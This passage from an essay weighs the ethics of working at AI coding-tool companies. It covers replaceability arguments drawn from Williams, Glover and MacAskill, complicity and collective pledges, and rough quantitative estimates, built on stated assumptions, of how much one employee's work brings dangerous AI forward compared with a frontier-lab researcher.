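Independent tools probably have more influence outside the frontier labs. University researchers, open-source programmers and smaller AI companies can't use the labs' unreleased models, so a good independent agent may be the best tool they can get. Some of what they publish helps the labs. This help is slower and less certain than direct use by the labs, since a lab has to find the work useful and might have done it anyway. An agent that became the standard tool for machine-learning research could still have a noticeable effect.

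## Does it matter that someone else would take the job?

People with doubts about their work often tell themselves that someone else would do it if they didn't. If that is true of coding tools, it hardly matters how much the tools speed up AI research, because one person's refusal leaves them as good as before. Written out in full, the replaceability argument goes like this:

1. If this person turns the job down, the company will hire somebody else.
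2. The replacement will do the work about as well.
3. People are responsible only for the difference their own choice makes.
4. Taking the job therefore does almost no harm.

Each premise has some truth in it, but each is weaker than it sounds.

### What happens when one person says no

A company that loses its preferred candidate can hire the next one, offer more money or leave the post empty. Economists describe the overall result with two elasticities. When pay rises by one percent, the number of people willing to do the work rises by S percent, the elasticity of labor supply, and the number of people companies want to employ falls by D percent, the elasticity of labor demand.

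When one person leaves a field of N workers, companies are a worker short, and pay rises by some small fraction x. The higher pay attracts S × N × x new workers and leads companies to cut D × N × x jobs. Pay stops rising when these two changes make up for the missing worker, so S × N × x + D × N × x = 1. The net loss of labor is the number of jobs cut, which equals D/(S + D). Since neither elasticity is normally negative, the loss is between zero and one worker.

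In a field of 10,000 engineers who earn $200,000 each, with S = 1.5 and D = 0.5, one departure raises pay by 0.005 percent, or $10 a year. On average, the higher pay attracts three quarters of a new engineer and removes a quarter of a job, so if four people left, the field would shrink by about one engineer.

The result depends heavily on the elasticities, which are again invented here.

| Situation | S | D | Net loss from one refusal |
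|---|---|---|---|
| Many people can do the job, and companies will pay what it takes to fill it | 3 | 0.2 | 0.06 workers |
| The example above | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 workers |
| Few people can do the job, and companies hire fewer when pay rises | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.75 workers |

This calculation applies only to someone who leaves the field. An engineer who turns down Replit and joins Cognition is still building coding tools. The calculation also describes the market after it has had time to adjust, so it leaves out a difference between resigning and declining an offer. If a company needs three months to replace an engineer who resigns, and the replacement works at half speed for another three, the company loses four and a half months of work, even if the replacement ends up just as good.

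### The replacement leaves a job too

The person who would otherwise take the job usually has one already, so hiring them creates a vacancy elsewhere. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the "Iteration Effect" and criticizes the simpler method of comparing a person only with their immediate replacement.

Suppose an engineer turns down a job at a coding-tool company to write hospital software. The company hires someone from a rival, the rival hires someone from a bank, and the bank doesn't replace them. The number of people building coding tools stays the same, and the refusal has in effect moved one engineer from banking to hospitals. If the rival hadn't replaced the person it lost, the coding-tool industry would have one fewer worker, even though the first company filled its vacancy.

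Let v be the chance that a company leaves a vacancy empty, and m the chance that a new hire comes from another company in the industry, which then has a vacancy of its own. The industry's expected loss from one departure is L = v + (1 − v) × m × L, which gives L = v/(1 − (1 − v)m). If companies leave one vacancy in ten empty, the expected loss at the first company alone is 0.1 workers. The loss across the industry is 0.18 workers if half of new hires come from within it, and 0.36 if 80 percent do.

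The effect of refusing the job also depends on which job the replacement leaves. If a coding-tool company hires from a frontier lab, the lab loses some labor, at least for a while. If it hires from a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, the refusal takes some labor away from safety work.

### Is the replacement as good?

80,000 Hours used to cite replaceability as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it retreated from that position and apologized for having made the argument look simpler than it is. The article's main point is that replaceability shows only that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller. If a job appears to do a lot of harm, the person who takes it could still be doing a lot even if their true impact is half as large.

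In its review of jobs at frontier labs, 80,000 Hours adds that a job offer is evidence against the second premise. The candidate the company chose will probably do the work better than the next one would, and so do more harm if the work is harmful.

That is right, but the gap may be small. If the abilities of 50 applicants follow a bell curve, the best is on average about 0.4 standard deviations above the second best. Interviews measure ability badly. If interview scores have a correlation of 0.5 with job performance, the expected gap in performance between the top two scorers is only about 0.2 standard deviations. If one standard deviation equals 20 percent of an engineer's output, the company loses about 4 percent by hiring its second choice. The gap could be far larger in research, where a few people may produce most of the important ideas.

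80,000 Hours also thinks talent is scarce at frontier labs, because they pay so well and hire so fast. At coding-tool companies in 2026, scarcity probably depends more on the role than on the company. People who can train large models seem hard to find, as Google's hiring from Windsurf and SpaceX's purchase of Cursor suggest. But a company hiring for its editor, billing system or customer integrations can choose from software engineers in general, and its remaining staff can use coding agents to cover part of the gap. There is little public evidence on how long these companies take to fill either kind of post.

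High pay is an ambiguous sign of how much difference one person makes by taking the job. It suggests that another engineer is worth a lot to the company, but a company that values engineers so highly is also unlikely to leave a post empty. If one candidate declines, the company will probably outbid another employer for a replacement, so any shortage will fall on that employer or on one it outbids in turn.

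An employee can find better evidence at work, such as how long the last few vacancies stayed open, whether the company had a second candidate it would have been happy to hire, and what happened to the project when the last engineer left. 80,000 Hours suggests asking a potential employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you, though a recruiter has reason to flatter the candidate.

80,000 Hours concludes that replaceability is usually too hard to model to deserve much weight. That seems too strong for ordinary product jobs. An engineer who knows the company had several equally good applicants can be fairly confident that taking the job added much less than one engineer's work, though a specialist in pretraining can't assume the same.

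### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known critic of the third premise is Bernard Williams, who tells the story of George in *Against Utilitarianism*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't easily find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to work, which strains the family. A laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons offers him a job. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a keener chemist who will push the research further.

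A utilitarian, who judges an act only by its effects on everyone's well-being, has good reason to tell George to accept, because his family gains and the weapons are developed more slowly. Williams objects that George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments that make him who he is, and utilitarians ask him to treat it as one more preference to add to the total. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* lists another of Williams's complaints, that utilitarians disregard the difference between doing and allowing, so they ignore whether George develops the weapons himself or merely fails to stop somebody else from doing so.

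Williams accepts that utilitarians can reach the right answer, but he objects that their way of thinking can't explain why the decision is hard (Pomona College course notes, 2021). In his other example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and a visitor named Jim can save nineteen by shooting one. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot.

The obvious objection is that George's refusal protects his integrity but could harm other people, because the keener chemist might produce deadlier weapons. Williams replies that George's unpleasant feeling about the work expresses his judgement that it is wrong, so he isn't refusing only to avoid the feeling. He thinks someone who treats such judgements as mere discomfort has lost part of his moral self.

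That reply has real force for an engineer who has long believed that nobody should hasten powerful AI, but much less for someone who is still deciding what to think and so has no commitment to betray.

George's choice is also harder than the one most coding-tool employees face, because his rival is more eager to do the work and his refusal would therefore make the outcome worse. An engineer who turns down a coding-tool company has no particular reason to expect a more dangerous replacement. Refusing would usually slow the work slightly or make no difference, so the engineer can refuse without making things worse for others.

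### Glover and the bean thieves

Some philosophers reject Williams's appeal to integrity but still distrust the excuse that someone else would do it. Jonathan Glover's "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975, cited here in the 2003 Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*) also discusses a scientist considering work on chemical weapons. Glover distinguishes the claim that one person makes only a tiny difference from the claim that they make none.

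Glover answers the claim about tiny differences with a story. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every plate instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit goes home believing that he harmed nobody, but the villagers have lost their lunch again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total harm, even if the harm he does to each villager is too small to notice. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

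Acceleration can work the same way. If 10,000 people contributed equally to bringing dangerous AI forward by a year, each would be responsible for about 53 minutes, which is too little for anyone to notice but more than zero.

The principle doesn't settle the scientist's case, though. A bandit who stays at home saves the villagers a hundred beans, but if the scientist turns down the job, somebody else may do the same research. Asking what would happen if everyone took such jobs doesn't help either. Glover accepts the philosopher David Lyons's point that the question has to describe the situation fully. It then becomes "What if everyone took such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it?", and the answer is still that little would change.

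Glover himself replies by counting the side effects. A scientist who refuses the job may find something more useful to do, while the rival, who probably cares less about usefulness, might not have done so if they hadn't got the job. Refusing on principle also makes the work a little less respectable among colleagues, where accepting would make it a little more so, and it leaves the scientist free to criticize the work without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job intending to work slowly has to deceive people every day, a habit that may spread to the rest of their life.

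These effects can be weak. Glover admits that a scientist with no influence, a large family and no other prospects might be right to accept. Critics of his approach object that principle, not calculation, should settle the question. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) raises a related objection about fairness: failing to do one's part may be wrong even when it adds to nobody's burden. Another worry is that people are biased in their own favor and will use the calculation to excuse whatever they want to do. Glover replies that a justification can be correct even if advertising it would be harmful. That may be true, but it doesn't much help an employee with valuable shares who can't tell whether their own calculation is biased.

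### Sophie at the oil company

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) gives the most direct defence of taking a controversial job. Its example is Sophie, a graduate who wants to do as much good as she can. As a charity worker she might save ten lives a week, but if her replacement would have saved nine, she adds only one. She could instead earn $150,000 a year and give away two thirds of it. Whoever took that job in her place would probably give very little, so nearly all of those donations would happen only because she took it.

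MacAskill then imagines that Sophie's best-paid option is a job at a petrochemical company, whose emissions harm people everywhere. Someone else would take the job if she didn't, so he sees no reason to expect her to raise emissions, and the people she gives to are better off. He compares her with Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. To answer Williams, he cites Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to support Karl Marx. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by taking the job than he would have by refusing it.

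The example makes different assumptions about Sophie's two careers. At the charity, she is slightly better than her replacement and so saves an extra life. But if she is also slightly better at petrochemical engineering, she may well help the company produce more oil. Similarly, the best applicant for a job building a coding agent will probably build a better one than the runner-up would.

MacAskill's first answer is that someone who cares about the harm may find ways to cause less of it, as Schindler did. A coding-tool employee can do this openly by arguing for safer features, but Glover's warning about deception applies to secretly doing bad work. MacAskill's second answer is that causing some extra harm can be justified if it is an unintended side effect and the good is much greater. He accepts that a slightly greater good isn't enough. On common moral views, for example, it would be wrong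 to cause the deaths of 100 civilians to save 101 others.

MacAskill's defence therefore covers far fewer people than the argument that someone else would do the job. It applies to an engineer who gives away a large part of a high salary, or does something else of great value that the replacement wouldn't, but not to one who keeps the money. He also warns that people in such jobs may burn out or come to share their colleagues' values, and suggests that they publicly announce their plan to donate or even sign a legally binding deed to do so.

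### Complicity

Complicity means sharing responsibility for a wrong by knowingly helping the people who commit it. On many moral views, a person can be complicit even if the wrong would have happened anyway. For example, 80,000 Hours says it would be wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman were just about to kill them.

Glover discusses a similar idea named after the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that a simple, brave person refuses to take part in lies, even if lies rule the world. Glover admires people who live like this but doubts that doing so is always right. He thinks readers confuse admiring a person's character with agreeing about what the person should do.

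Participants in *Will working here advance AGI?* argued about complicity more heatedly. One compared AI research to Napoleon's army, which offered ambitious young Frenchmen a career while spreading death across Europe. Another saw replaceability as a reason to take the job, because if a company is choosing between two engineers, it is surely better if it hires the one who worries about AI. The participant added that this engineer must fight any reckless decision by complaining to the boss, leaking to the press or even chaining themselves to the server. A critic compared that plan to joining the SS to reform it from within. The reply was that AI is morally neutral technology, which at worst resembles a nuclear weapon and at best does enormous good.

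The comparison with the SS fails for coding tools, because most people use them for harmless work and their makers don't intend a catastrophe. But the critic was right to distrust the plan, because a more conscientious employee improves the outcome only if they get a chance to influence an important decision and take it. Many engineering jobs offer few such chances.

Some jobs make an employee more complicit than others, even if someone else would take them. An engineer who makes Replit easier for beginners gives frontier research very little help and doesn't intend to give any. An engineer at SpaceX who speeds up the training of Grok contributes to it directly and knowingly.

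### Refusing together

Engineers who refuse jobs as a group might achieve more per person than those who refuse alone if their numbers change what companies do or what other engineers think. Without those effects, coordinating adds nothing in this simple model. In the example market of 10,000 engineers, 1,000 departures would raise pay by about 5 percent and shrink the field by about 250 engineers. That is a quarter of an engineer per departure, the same as when one person leaves alone.

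A participant in the 2022 discussion suggested an "adequacy pledge". Researchers and engineers would promise to work only for organizations that met six standards of responsible AI development, based on guidelines by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Companies could then see how much talent they were losing by falling short. When an individual quietly declines an offer, the company may instead assume that the salary was too low.

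A small chance of tipping a company's decision can justify signing a pledge. Suppose 1,000 engineers can sign, and the company will change its policy once a certain number do. If one engineer thinks every number of other signers from 0 to 999 is equally likely, their signature has a 1-in-1,000 chance of tipping the decision, so its expected value is a thousandth of the value of the policy change. That is an equal share among the 1,000 engineers, just as each of Glover's hundred bandits bears a hundredth of the harm. But if the pledge is already clearly going to fail, one more signature won't change the outcome.

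Glover describes another way that numbers matter, which he calls a spiral. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too. Refusals could spread the same way if each one made the next person less embarrassed to refuse. But Glover warns that people usually can't tell where a spiral starts or how fast it will grow, so an employee shouldn't count on starting one.

A pledge to refuse work would probably affect model training more than coding tools in general. A few hundred refusals make little difference to companies that can recruit from the whole software industry, but they could matter a lot if only a few thousand people can do the work. But if the engineers most concerned about safety all refuse, the people left making decisions will be those who worry least. Signers could reduce the risk of a pointless sacrifice by agreeing that the pledge binds nobody until enough people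 have joined.

### Safety jobs are replaceable too

Anyone who justifies a job at a coding-tool company by saying that someone else would take it has to apply the same argument to safety work. Another researcher might have tested the agent for dangerous behavior, just as another engineer would have built it. 80,000 Hours regretted that its early statements may have discouraged people from taking valuable jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours, because someone else would do them.

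The discount can differ between the two jobs. The elasticity formula also applies to people who enter a field, each of whom adds D/(S + D) of a worker to it. If that fraction is 0.2 for coding tools and 0.6 for a specialized kind of safety research, an engineer who switches to safety removes 0.2 of a worker from coding tools and adds 0.6 of a worker to safety. If a safety organization has money for only one post and has another equally good candidate, the engineer adds almost nothing by taking it.

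Donations are much harder to replace. 80,000 Hours thinks that when someone gives at least 30 percent of their income to charity, the money very likely wouldn't have been donated otherwise, because so few people give that much.

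## How does one employee's effect compare with that of someone at a frontier lab?

On rough assumptions, a year's work by an average researcher at a frontier lab brings dangerous AI forward by about ten minutes, and a year's work by an employee of an independent coding-tool company by about ten seconds. Most of the inputs are guesses, so neither figure is very reliable. Comparing them is more useful because it shows what would have to be true for the tool company's employee to have the larger effect.

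### Earlier estimates

A contributor to 80,000 Hours' collection of anonymous advice made the simplest estimate. Around 6,000 authors attended the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so one more person makes that group 1/6,000 larger. If AI progress sped up in proportion, a year of that person's work would bring later systems forward by 365/6,000 days, or about 88 minutes. The contributor thought someone worried about AI would probably do enough good inside the field to far outweigh that speedup, but said the argument didn't apply to big actors such as labs and funders.

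80,000 Hours thinks this kind of argument has some merit but is wary of it, because people can use it to justify unethical actions. The estimate is also crude. Many conference papers have little to do with frontier models, so someone at a lab may count for more than 1/6,000. They could also count for less, because doubling the number of researchers probably wouldn't double the speed of progress, and somebody else might have done the same work.

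An engineer's side project to automate part of coding prompted a more ambitious calculation on a forum. By that estimate, a typical small AI project, about 400 hours of work, takes a combined 17 years from the lives of everyone alive today, because faster AI would raise the risk of extinction. That is about 370 hours of life lost for each hour worked, but the whole project takes less than a tenth of a second from each of eight billion people. The person who made the calculation later noticed a flaw in it: if nobody can make AI any safer, speeding it up looks good, because the benefits come sooner.

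Another participant objected that an average project is a poor guide to any particular one, since the big labs do most of the work that advances frontier AI. Ordinary AI projects might even slow progress by drawing people away from that work. This participant thought a coding tool's effect depended mainly on whether researchers at the big labs would use it and work faster. The person who made the calculation agreed, and added that an engineer who would otherwise have joined a lab might do less harm by working on a side project.

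### Following the work to the frontier

One more person at a lab with N research staff raises its research labor by a fraction 1/N. If the lab's progress rises by b percent for each extra one percent of labor, it speeds up by b/N. But the lab makes only a share s of all frontier progress, and only a share r of the person's work is additional, meaning that nobody else would have done it. A year's work therefore brings later systems forward by

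365 × b × r × s / N days.

An independent coding-tool company speeds up research at the labs through the people there who use its product. Suppose a share f of all frontier researchers use it, and it makes each of them faster by a fraction a than the next-best tool would. Frontier progress then rises by b × f × a. If M employees contribute equally to that gain, one of them brings later systems forward by

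365 × f × a × b × r / M days.

Every value in this table is an assumption, and the letters have different meanings from those in earlier formulas.

| Input | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| b | percentage gain in progress from one percent more research labor | 0.4 |
| r | share of a person's work that nobody else would have done | 0.3 |
| s | the lab's share of frontier progress | 0.3 |
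| N | the lab's research staff | 2,000 |
| f | share of frontier researchers who use the tool | 10% |
| a | gain in research speed over the next-best tool | 1.3% |
| M | the tool company's staff | 500 |

With these values, the lab employee brings AI forward by about 9.5 minutes and the tool company's employee by about 10 seconds, so the lab employee's effect is 58 times as large. The ratio s/N is 1/6,667, close to the conference estimate, so almost all of the drop from 88 minutes comes from b and r.

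Three of the values have some basis, and the other four are guesses. OpenAI reportedly spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on computing power for research in 2024. In a simple economic model, a company that divides its budget efficiently spends a share on labor equal to labor's elasticity, which here would be 0.41. The value of r is slightly above the quarter of a worker lost in the earlier labor-market example. The 1.3 percent comes from the earlier example of a tool that doubles coding speed when its closest rival makes coding 1.9 times as fast.

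### When would the tool company's employee matter more?

Both formulas contain b and r, which cancel out if they are the same for both people. The tool company's employee then has the larger effect when f × a is greater than s × M/N, which is 7.5 percent here. The product would therefore have to make frontier researchers as a group more than 7.5 percent faster than the next-best tools would.

If every frontier researcher used a tool that made them 10 percent faster than the next-best tool would, each of the 500 people who make it would bring AI forward by 12.6 minutes, more than the lab employee does. The independent company in the table speeds up researchers by far less, an average of only 0.13 percent, because 10 percent of them gain 1.3 percent each.

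The threshold is lower for smaller companies. For a firm of 20 people it is 0.3 percent. A tool with the same 1.3 percent advantage would add about 0.4 percent if every researcher at one large lab used it. Engineers at a small specialist company that sells to a lab's training teams could therefore have more influence per person than the lab's own staff.

The teams inside labs that build agents such as Claude Code and Codex may also have large effects. Suppose 100 people build the agent that one lab's researchers use, those researchers make up 30 percent of all frontier researchers, and the agent makes them 5 percent faster than any alternative would. Each of the 100 then brings AI forward by about 9.5 minutes, as much as the average researcher there does. If the agent makes the researchers 10 percent faster, each of the 100 brings AI forward by about 19 minutes.

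Differences in r can widen the gap between the two employers. If half of a lab researcher's work is additional but only a tenth of a product engineer's is, the researcher has nearly 300 times the engineer's effect.

### How large is the tool's advantage?

METR (2026) uses a different formula to turn faster coding into faster research. It treats research output Y as a combination of code and everything else:

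Y = q_n^β × q_o^(1−β)

Here q_n is the quantity of code, q_o is the quantity of other work, and β is the share of their time that researchers spend coding. Economists call this formula a Cobb-Douglas production function. If AI multiplies the quantity of code by u and leaves the other work unchanged, research output rises by a factor of u^β.

When coding takes 40 percent of the time, a tool that doubles coding speed has an advantage of about 2.1 percent over one that makes coding 1.9 times as fast, since (2/1.9)^0.4 ≈ 1.021. That raises the tool company employee's figure from 10 seconds to 16 seconds.

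The two methods' results differ more as tools get better. If the better tool makes coding 10 times as fast and its rival makes it 9.5 times as fast, the earlier method gives an advantage of only 0.3 percent, while METR's formula still gives 2.1 percent. METR's figure is higher because its Cobb-Douglas function assumes researchers can replace other work with code, for instance by trying several versions of an idea instead of thinking longer about which to try. Researchers can surely do this sometimes, but each version also needs chips and somebody to read the results.

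Neither method helps much if the tool speeds up work of little value. METR gives the example of researchers who use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken them much longer without AI but isn't important to their project. A tool company could truthfully advertise the hours saved on such dashboards even if its tool hadn't brought the next frontier model any closer.

### Do labs need more labor or more chips?

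The value of b depends on whether a shortage of researchers or of computing power is holding AI research back. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time that machine-learning experiments take to run as the main constraint on how much faster progress could become. If they are right, b is low, and both the lab researcher and the tool company's engineer matter less than the table suggests.

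*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes in its main model that labor has zero effect on progress in algorithms, which depends instead on computing power for experiments. The paper defends this assumption as plausible and convenient, and tries adding human researchers in an appendix. Under the main assumption, neither an extra researcher nor a better coding tool speeds up progress, so only the money that reaches the labs still matters. METR found that Anthropic had no clear shortage of computing power for the next year, which is a reason to doubt that labor's effect is as low as zero.

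A more general formula appears in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If K is research computing power and L is research labor, which can come from people or AI, research output is

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weight γ is between 0 and 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between labor and chips. When σ is 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, and b is always 1 − γ. When σ is below 1, labor and chips need each other, and b falls as labor becomes more plentiful:

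b = (1 − γ)L^ρ / (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)

According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, there is no good estimate of how much AI research needs both chips and labor. It cites an estimate of 0.7 for σ in American manufacturing, which makes ρ about −0.4. Suppose ρ were the same for AI research, and b were 0.4 when K and L were both 1. If AI then doubled a lab's labor while its chips stayed the same, b would fall to 0.34. If AI multiplied it by ten, b would fall to 0.21, which would cut the lab employee's figure to 5 minutes and the tool company employee's to 5 seconds.

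Manufacturing is a poor stand-in for AI research, so these numbers show only the direction of the effect. For people who build coding agents, that direction means each further improvement is worth less as the agents add more labor, unless the labs also get more chips.

### Effects through money

A tool company's payments also help the labs buy chips. Let P be what the company pays them in a year, u the share they wouldn't have received otherwise, t the share they spend on training and experiments, and T what all the frontier labs together spend on these. If progress rises by e percent for each extra one percent of that spending, one employee brings later systems forward by

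365 × e × r × P × u × t / (T × M) days.

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* estimates that labs use about 60 percent of their computing power to serve customers, 30 percent to train the next model and 10 percent for experiments, but calls these numbers "extremely rough". The last two shares suggest that t is about 0.4, although they describe computing power, not income.

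The other inputs are assumptions: the company pays $300 million a year, a fifth of that is additional, the frontier labs spend $100 billion on training and experiments, and e is 0.6. The value of e follows if b is 0.4 and doubling both labor and chips doubles progress. Under these assumptions, each of 500 employees adds about $36,000 a year to the labs' income and brings AI forward by less than 3 seconds.

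A company that pays the labs far more has a larger effect. Cursor's costs of serving customers ran at about $3.6 billion a year in spring 2026, according to the figures cited earlier. If all of that had gone to the labs and the other inputs stayed the same, each employee would have brought AI forward by 33 seconds through money alone. If investors gave the labs another five dollars for every additional dollar of income, the 3 seconds in the first example would become about 16. No one has measured how much investment each additional dollar of income attracts.

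### Which inputs matter most?

In the two labor formulas, doubling any input in the numerator doubles the result. The inputs with the widest range of plausible values therefore matter most. This table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | Lab employee | Tool company's employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.1 to 0.6 | 2.4 to 14 minutes | 2.5 to 15 seconds |
| r | 0.06 to 0.75 | 1.9 to 24 minutes | 2 to 25 seconds |
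| s | 5% to 50% | 1.6 to 16 minutes | no change |
| N | 5,000 to 500 | 3.8 to 38 minutes | no change |
| f | 1% to 100% | no change | 1 to 98 seconds |
| a | 0.1% to 10% | no change | 0.8 to 76 seconds |
| M | 2,000 to 100 | no change | 2.5 to 49 seconds |

The estimate for the tool company is less certain than the one for the lab, mainly because f and a could each be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Either could also be zero, since a lab might ban outside tools for security reasons or have its own agent that is just as good. The company would then affect frontier research only through money, competition and ideas.

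Employees can improve on these guesses. Someone who knows that no frontier lab is a customer can set f close to zero, and someone whose largest account is a lab's training team should set it much higher. The advantage a is harder to estimate because benchmark scores don't measure how fast researchers work. If a lab tried several tools and chose this one, that is some evidence that a is above zero.

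### How much does the job matter?

Individual effects vary widely around a company's average. Another contributor to the 80,000 Hours collection thought top researchers and engineers single-handedly contribute a large part of all progress. If the most productive tenth of a lab's staff make half its progress, each of them brings AI forward by about 47 minutes a year, and each of the others by about 5 minutes.

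The next table compares jobs under the same assumptions, except where the middle column gives different ones.

| Job | Assumption | Effect of a year's work |
|---|---|---|
| Training models at a leading lab | among the tenth of staff who make half the progress | 47 minutes |
| Average research job at a leading lab | no change | 9.5 minutes |
| Training models at SpaceXAI | the lab makes 5% of frontier progress with 1,000 research staff | 3.2 minutes |
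| Harness engineering at a tool company | 50 people produce all of the tool's advantage | 98 seconds |
| Sales at a lab | sells $2 million more than a replacement would, and the labs as a group gain a fifth of it | 30 seconds |
| Sales at a tool company | the same, but only half of the money reaches labs | 15 seconds |
| Interface design at a tool company | affects income but not researchers' speed | 3 seconds |

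Harness engineers rank high among tool-company staff because they make the agent better, but their figure depends on frontier researchers using the product. At a company that sells only to beginners, a harness engineer's effect is closer to the interface designer's. A designer could also matter more than the table shows, because an interface that lets one researcher supervise ten agents instead of five makes research faster, and that gain should be counted in *a*.

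Salespeople at coding-tool companies and frontier labs have surprisingly similar effects on the pace of AI. A salesperson at a lab often wins customers who would otherwise have paid another lab, which does little to advance the frontier as a whole. This is one reason working at a frontier lab doesn't automatically give someone a large effect.

Raising money can matter far more than selling. A contributor to the 80,000 Hours collection singled out fundraising for a lab and publicity that hypes its results as jobs with unusually large effects on AI progress. The money formula supports this. Suppose a lab raises $1 billion that it wouldn't have raised without one executive, and a fifth of it is new money for the frontier labs as a group. If the lab spends it in the same proportions as its other income, the executive has brought AI forward by about 4 hours. A tool-company founder who raises $1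 billion and passes half of it on to labs in fees would bring AI forward by about 2 hours. That founder has a much larger effect than nearly any engineer at either company, although very few people have been essential to a funding round.

The effect of engineers who train models at an independent tool company is the hardest to estimate. If their model trails the frontier and no lab learns from it, they may have almost no direct effect. If the company catches up, or a lab buys it, the lab formula applies instead. Another of the 80,000 Hours contributors suggests judging by the content of the work. Making it cheaper to train large models that understand the world, through better architectures, optimizers or low-precision arithmetic, removes a likely bottleneck on the way to AGI. Such work matters less if it suits only today's models and hardware, or if other people are already doing something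 very similar. On this view, someone at a tool company who finds a cheaper way to pretrain a model should be more worried than someone at a lab who adjusts the wording of a chatbot's answers.

Rare discoveries can also add a lot to an employee's expected effect. One contributor imagined a stroke of genius that brought AGI forward by six months, and thought the person might do best not to tell their employer. If an engineer has a one-in-100,000 chance of such an insight each year, it adds about 2.6 minutes to their expected effect. That is about a quarter of the lab employee's 9.5 minutes, but 16 times the tool company employee's 10 seconds. People at both companies can have such insights, though someone who works on training methods all day is more likely to.

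### What do these estimates leave out?

The formulas measure progress at today's pace, which may change before dangerous AI arrives. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses an equation in which the level of algorithms, A, improves at a rate proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is computing power for experiments and a higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. If λ is 1 and E doubles every year, then in two years the labs would need only a quarter of a day to do what takes them a day now. If dangerous AI is two years away, the lab employee's 9.5 minutes of progress today would therefore bring it forward by only about 2.4 minutes, and the tool company employee's 10 seconds would bring it forward by 2.5 seconds. Early gains would grow instead if AI progress sped up further AI progress strongly enough.

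The 10-second estimate also leaves out several effects. A lab can copy a tool company's design, train on its users' data, or release a model sooner because the company's customers can easily switch to a rival. These would all raise the estimate. But a company that sends requests to cheap open models can reduce the labs' income, and one that hires researchers away from the labs may slow them down, so a few employees could slow AI down overall. The lab figure is incomplete too, because a breakthrough at one lab pushes the others to hurry and often gives them something to copy.

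The tool formula may count the limit from scarce chips twice. The 1.3 percent comes from a calculation in which coding takes up only part of research time, and researchers spend some of the rest waiting for experiments. Multiplying by b adjusts for scarce chips again. Without that second adjustment, the estimate would rise from 10 seconds to about 25, which is still far below the lab figure.

### Can ten seconds matter?

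The harm from a ten-second speedup adds up because it affects everyone alive, as with Glover's stolen beans. Suppose a one-year delay would cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. Bringing AI forward by a year would then cause 80 million expected deaths (eight billion people multiplied by the one-point increase in risk). For each year of work, the tool company's employee would account for about 25 of those deaths and the lab employee for about 1,400.

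Faster AI might also save lives. If it could prevent all of the roughly 62 million deaths a year, getting it 10 seconds sooner would save about 19 people. The tool company's employee would then cause a net loss of about 6 expected lives a year. If a year's delay cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, the same work would cause 2.5 expected deaths and prevent 19. The formulas estimate only the size of the effect, not whether it is good or bad.

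The size of the harm still matters when an employee weighs it against any good they might do. Under the one-point assumption, even if faster AI saved nobody, the tool company's employee could offset the harm from a year's work by lowering extinction risk by about 3 in a billion, while the lab employee would have to lower it by about 180 in a billion.

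## What can an employee do about safety without changing jobs?

Employees can donate money without anyone's permission. Moving to different work usually requires a manager's agreement, changing the product requires a team's, and changing company policy requires the executives'. Anyone can speak out in public, but the effect depends on how governments, other companies and other employees respond. A donation could plausibly offset the small harm estimated for an ordinary job at a coding-tool company. Influencing company policy might do more good, but few employees have much influence over it.

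### Giving away part of a salary

An engineer who earns $200,000 a year and gives a tenth of it to AI safety research would donate $20,000 a year. If one more safety researcher costs $250,000 a year, including computing power and office costs, the donation would cover 8 percent of that cost. The salary and the cost of a researcher are assumptions, but a donor can ask an organization what its next hire would cost.

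If a year's delay would cut extinction risk by one percentage point, as assumed earlier, a year's work at the tool company raises the risk by about 3 in a billion. The gift offsets this if a year of one researcher's work lowers the risk by about 40 in a billion. That seems easily achievable. If 10,000 people worked on reducing AI risk and together cut it by one percentage point a year, each would cut it by an average of 1,000 in a billion. Even if an extra researcher achieved only a tenth of that, the gift would lower the risk by more than twice as much as the job raised it.

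The same gift wouldn't offset an average research job at a frontier lab. The estimated harm from such a job is about 180 in a billion a year, so a year of the funded researcher's work would have to lower the risk by about 2,250 in a billion, more than double the average in this example.

Owning company shares makes the donor's judgement less reliable. An engineer who owned 0.01 percent of Cursor when SpaceX bought it for $60 billion would have received about $6 million in SpaceX shares. A one percent rise in the share price would be worth $60,000, three times the yearly gift in the example. Promising the shares to charity reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because the charity also gets more if the company grows.

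80,000 Hours warns that pay that rewards people for staying can keep them in a job after they think they should leave. It adds that governments and independent testing groups may hesitate to hire someone who still has a stake in an AI company. Selling shares on a fixed schedule, as soon as the company allows it, helps with both problems, though the employee misses any later rise in the share price.

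### Choosing what to work on

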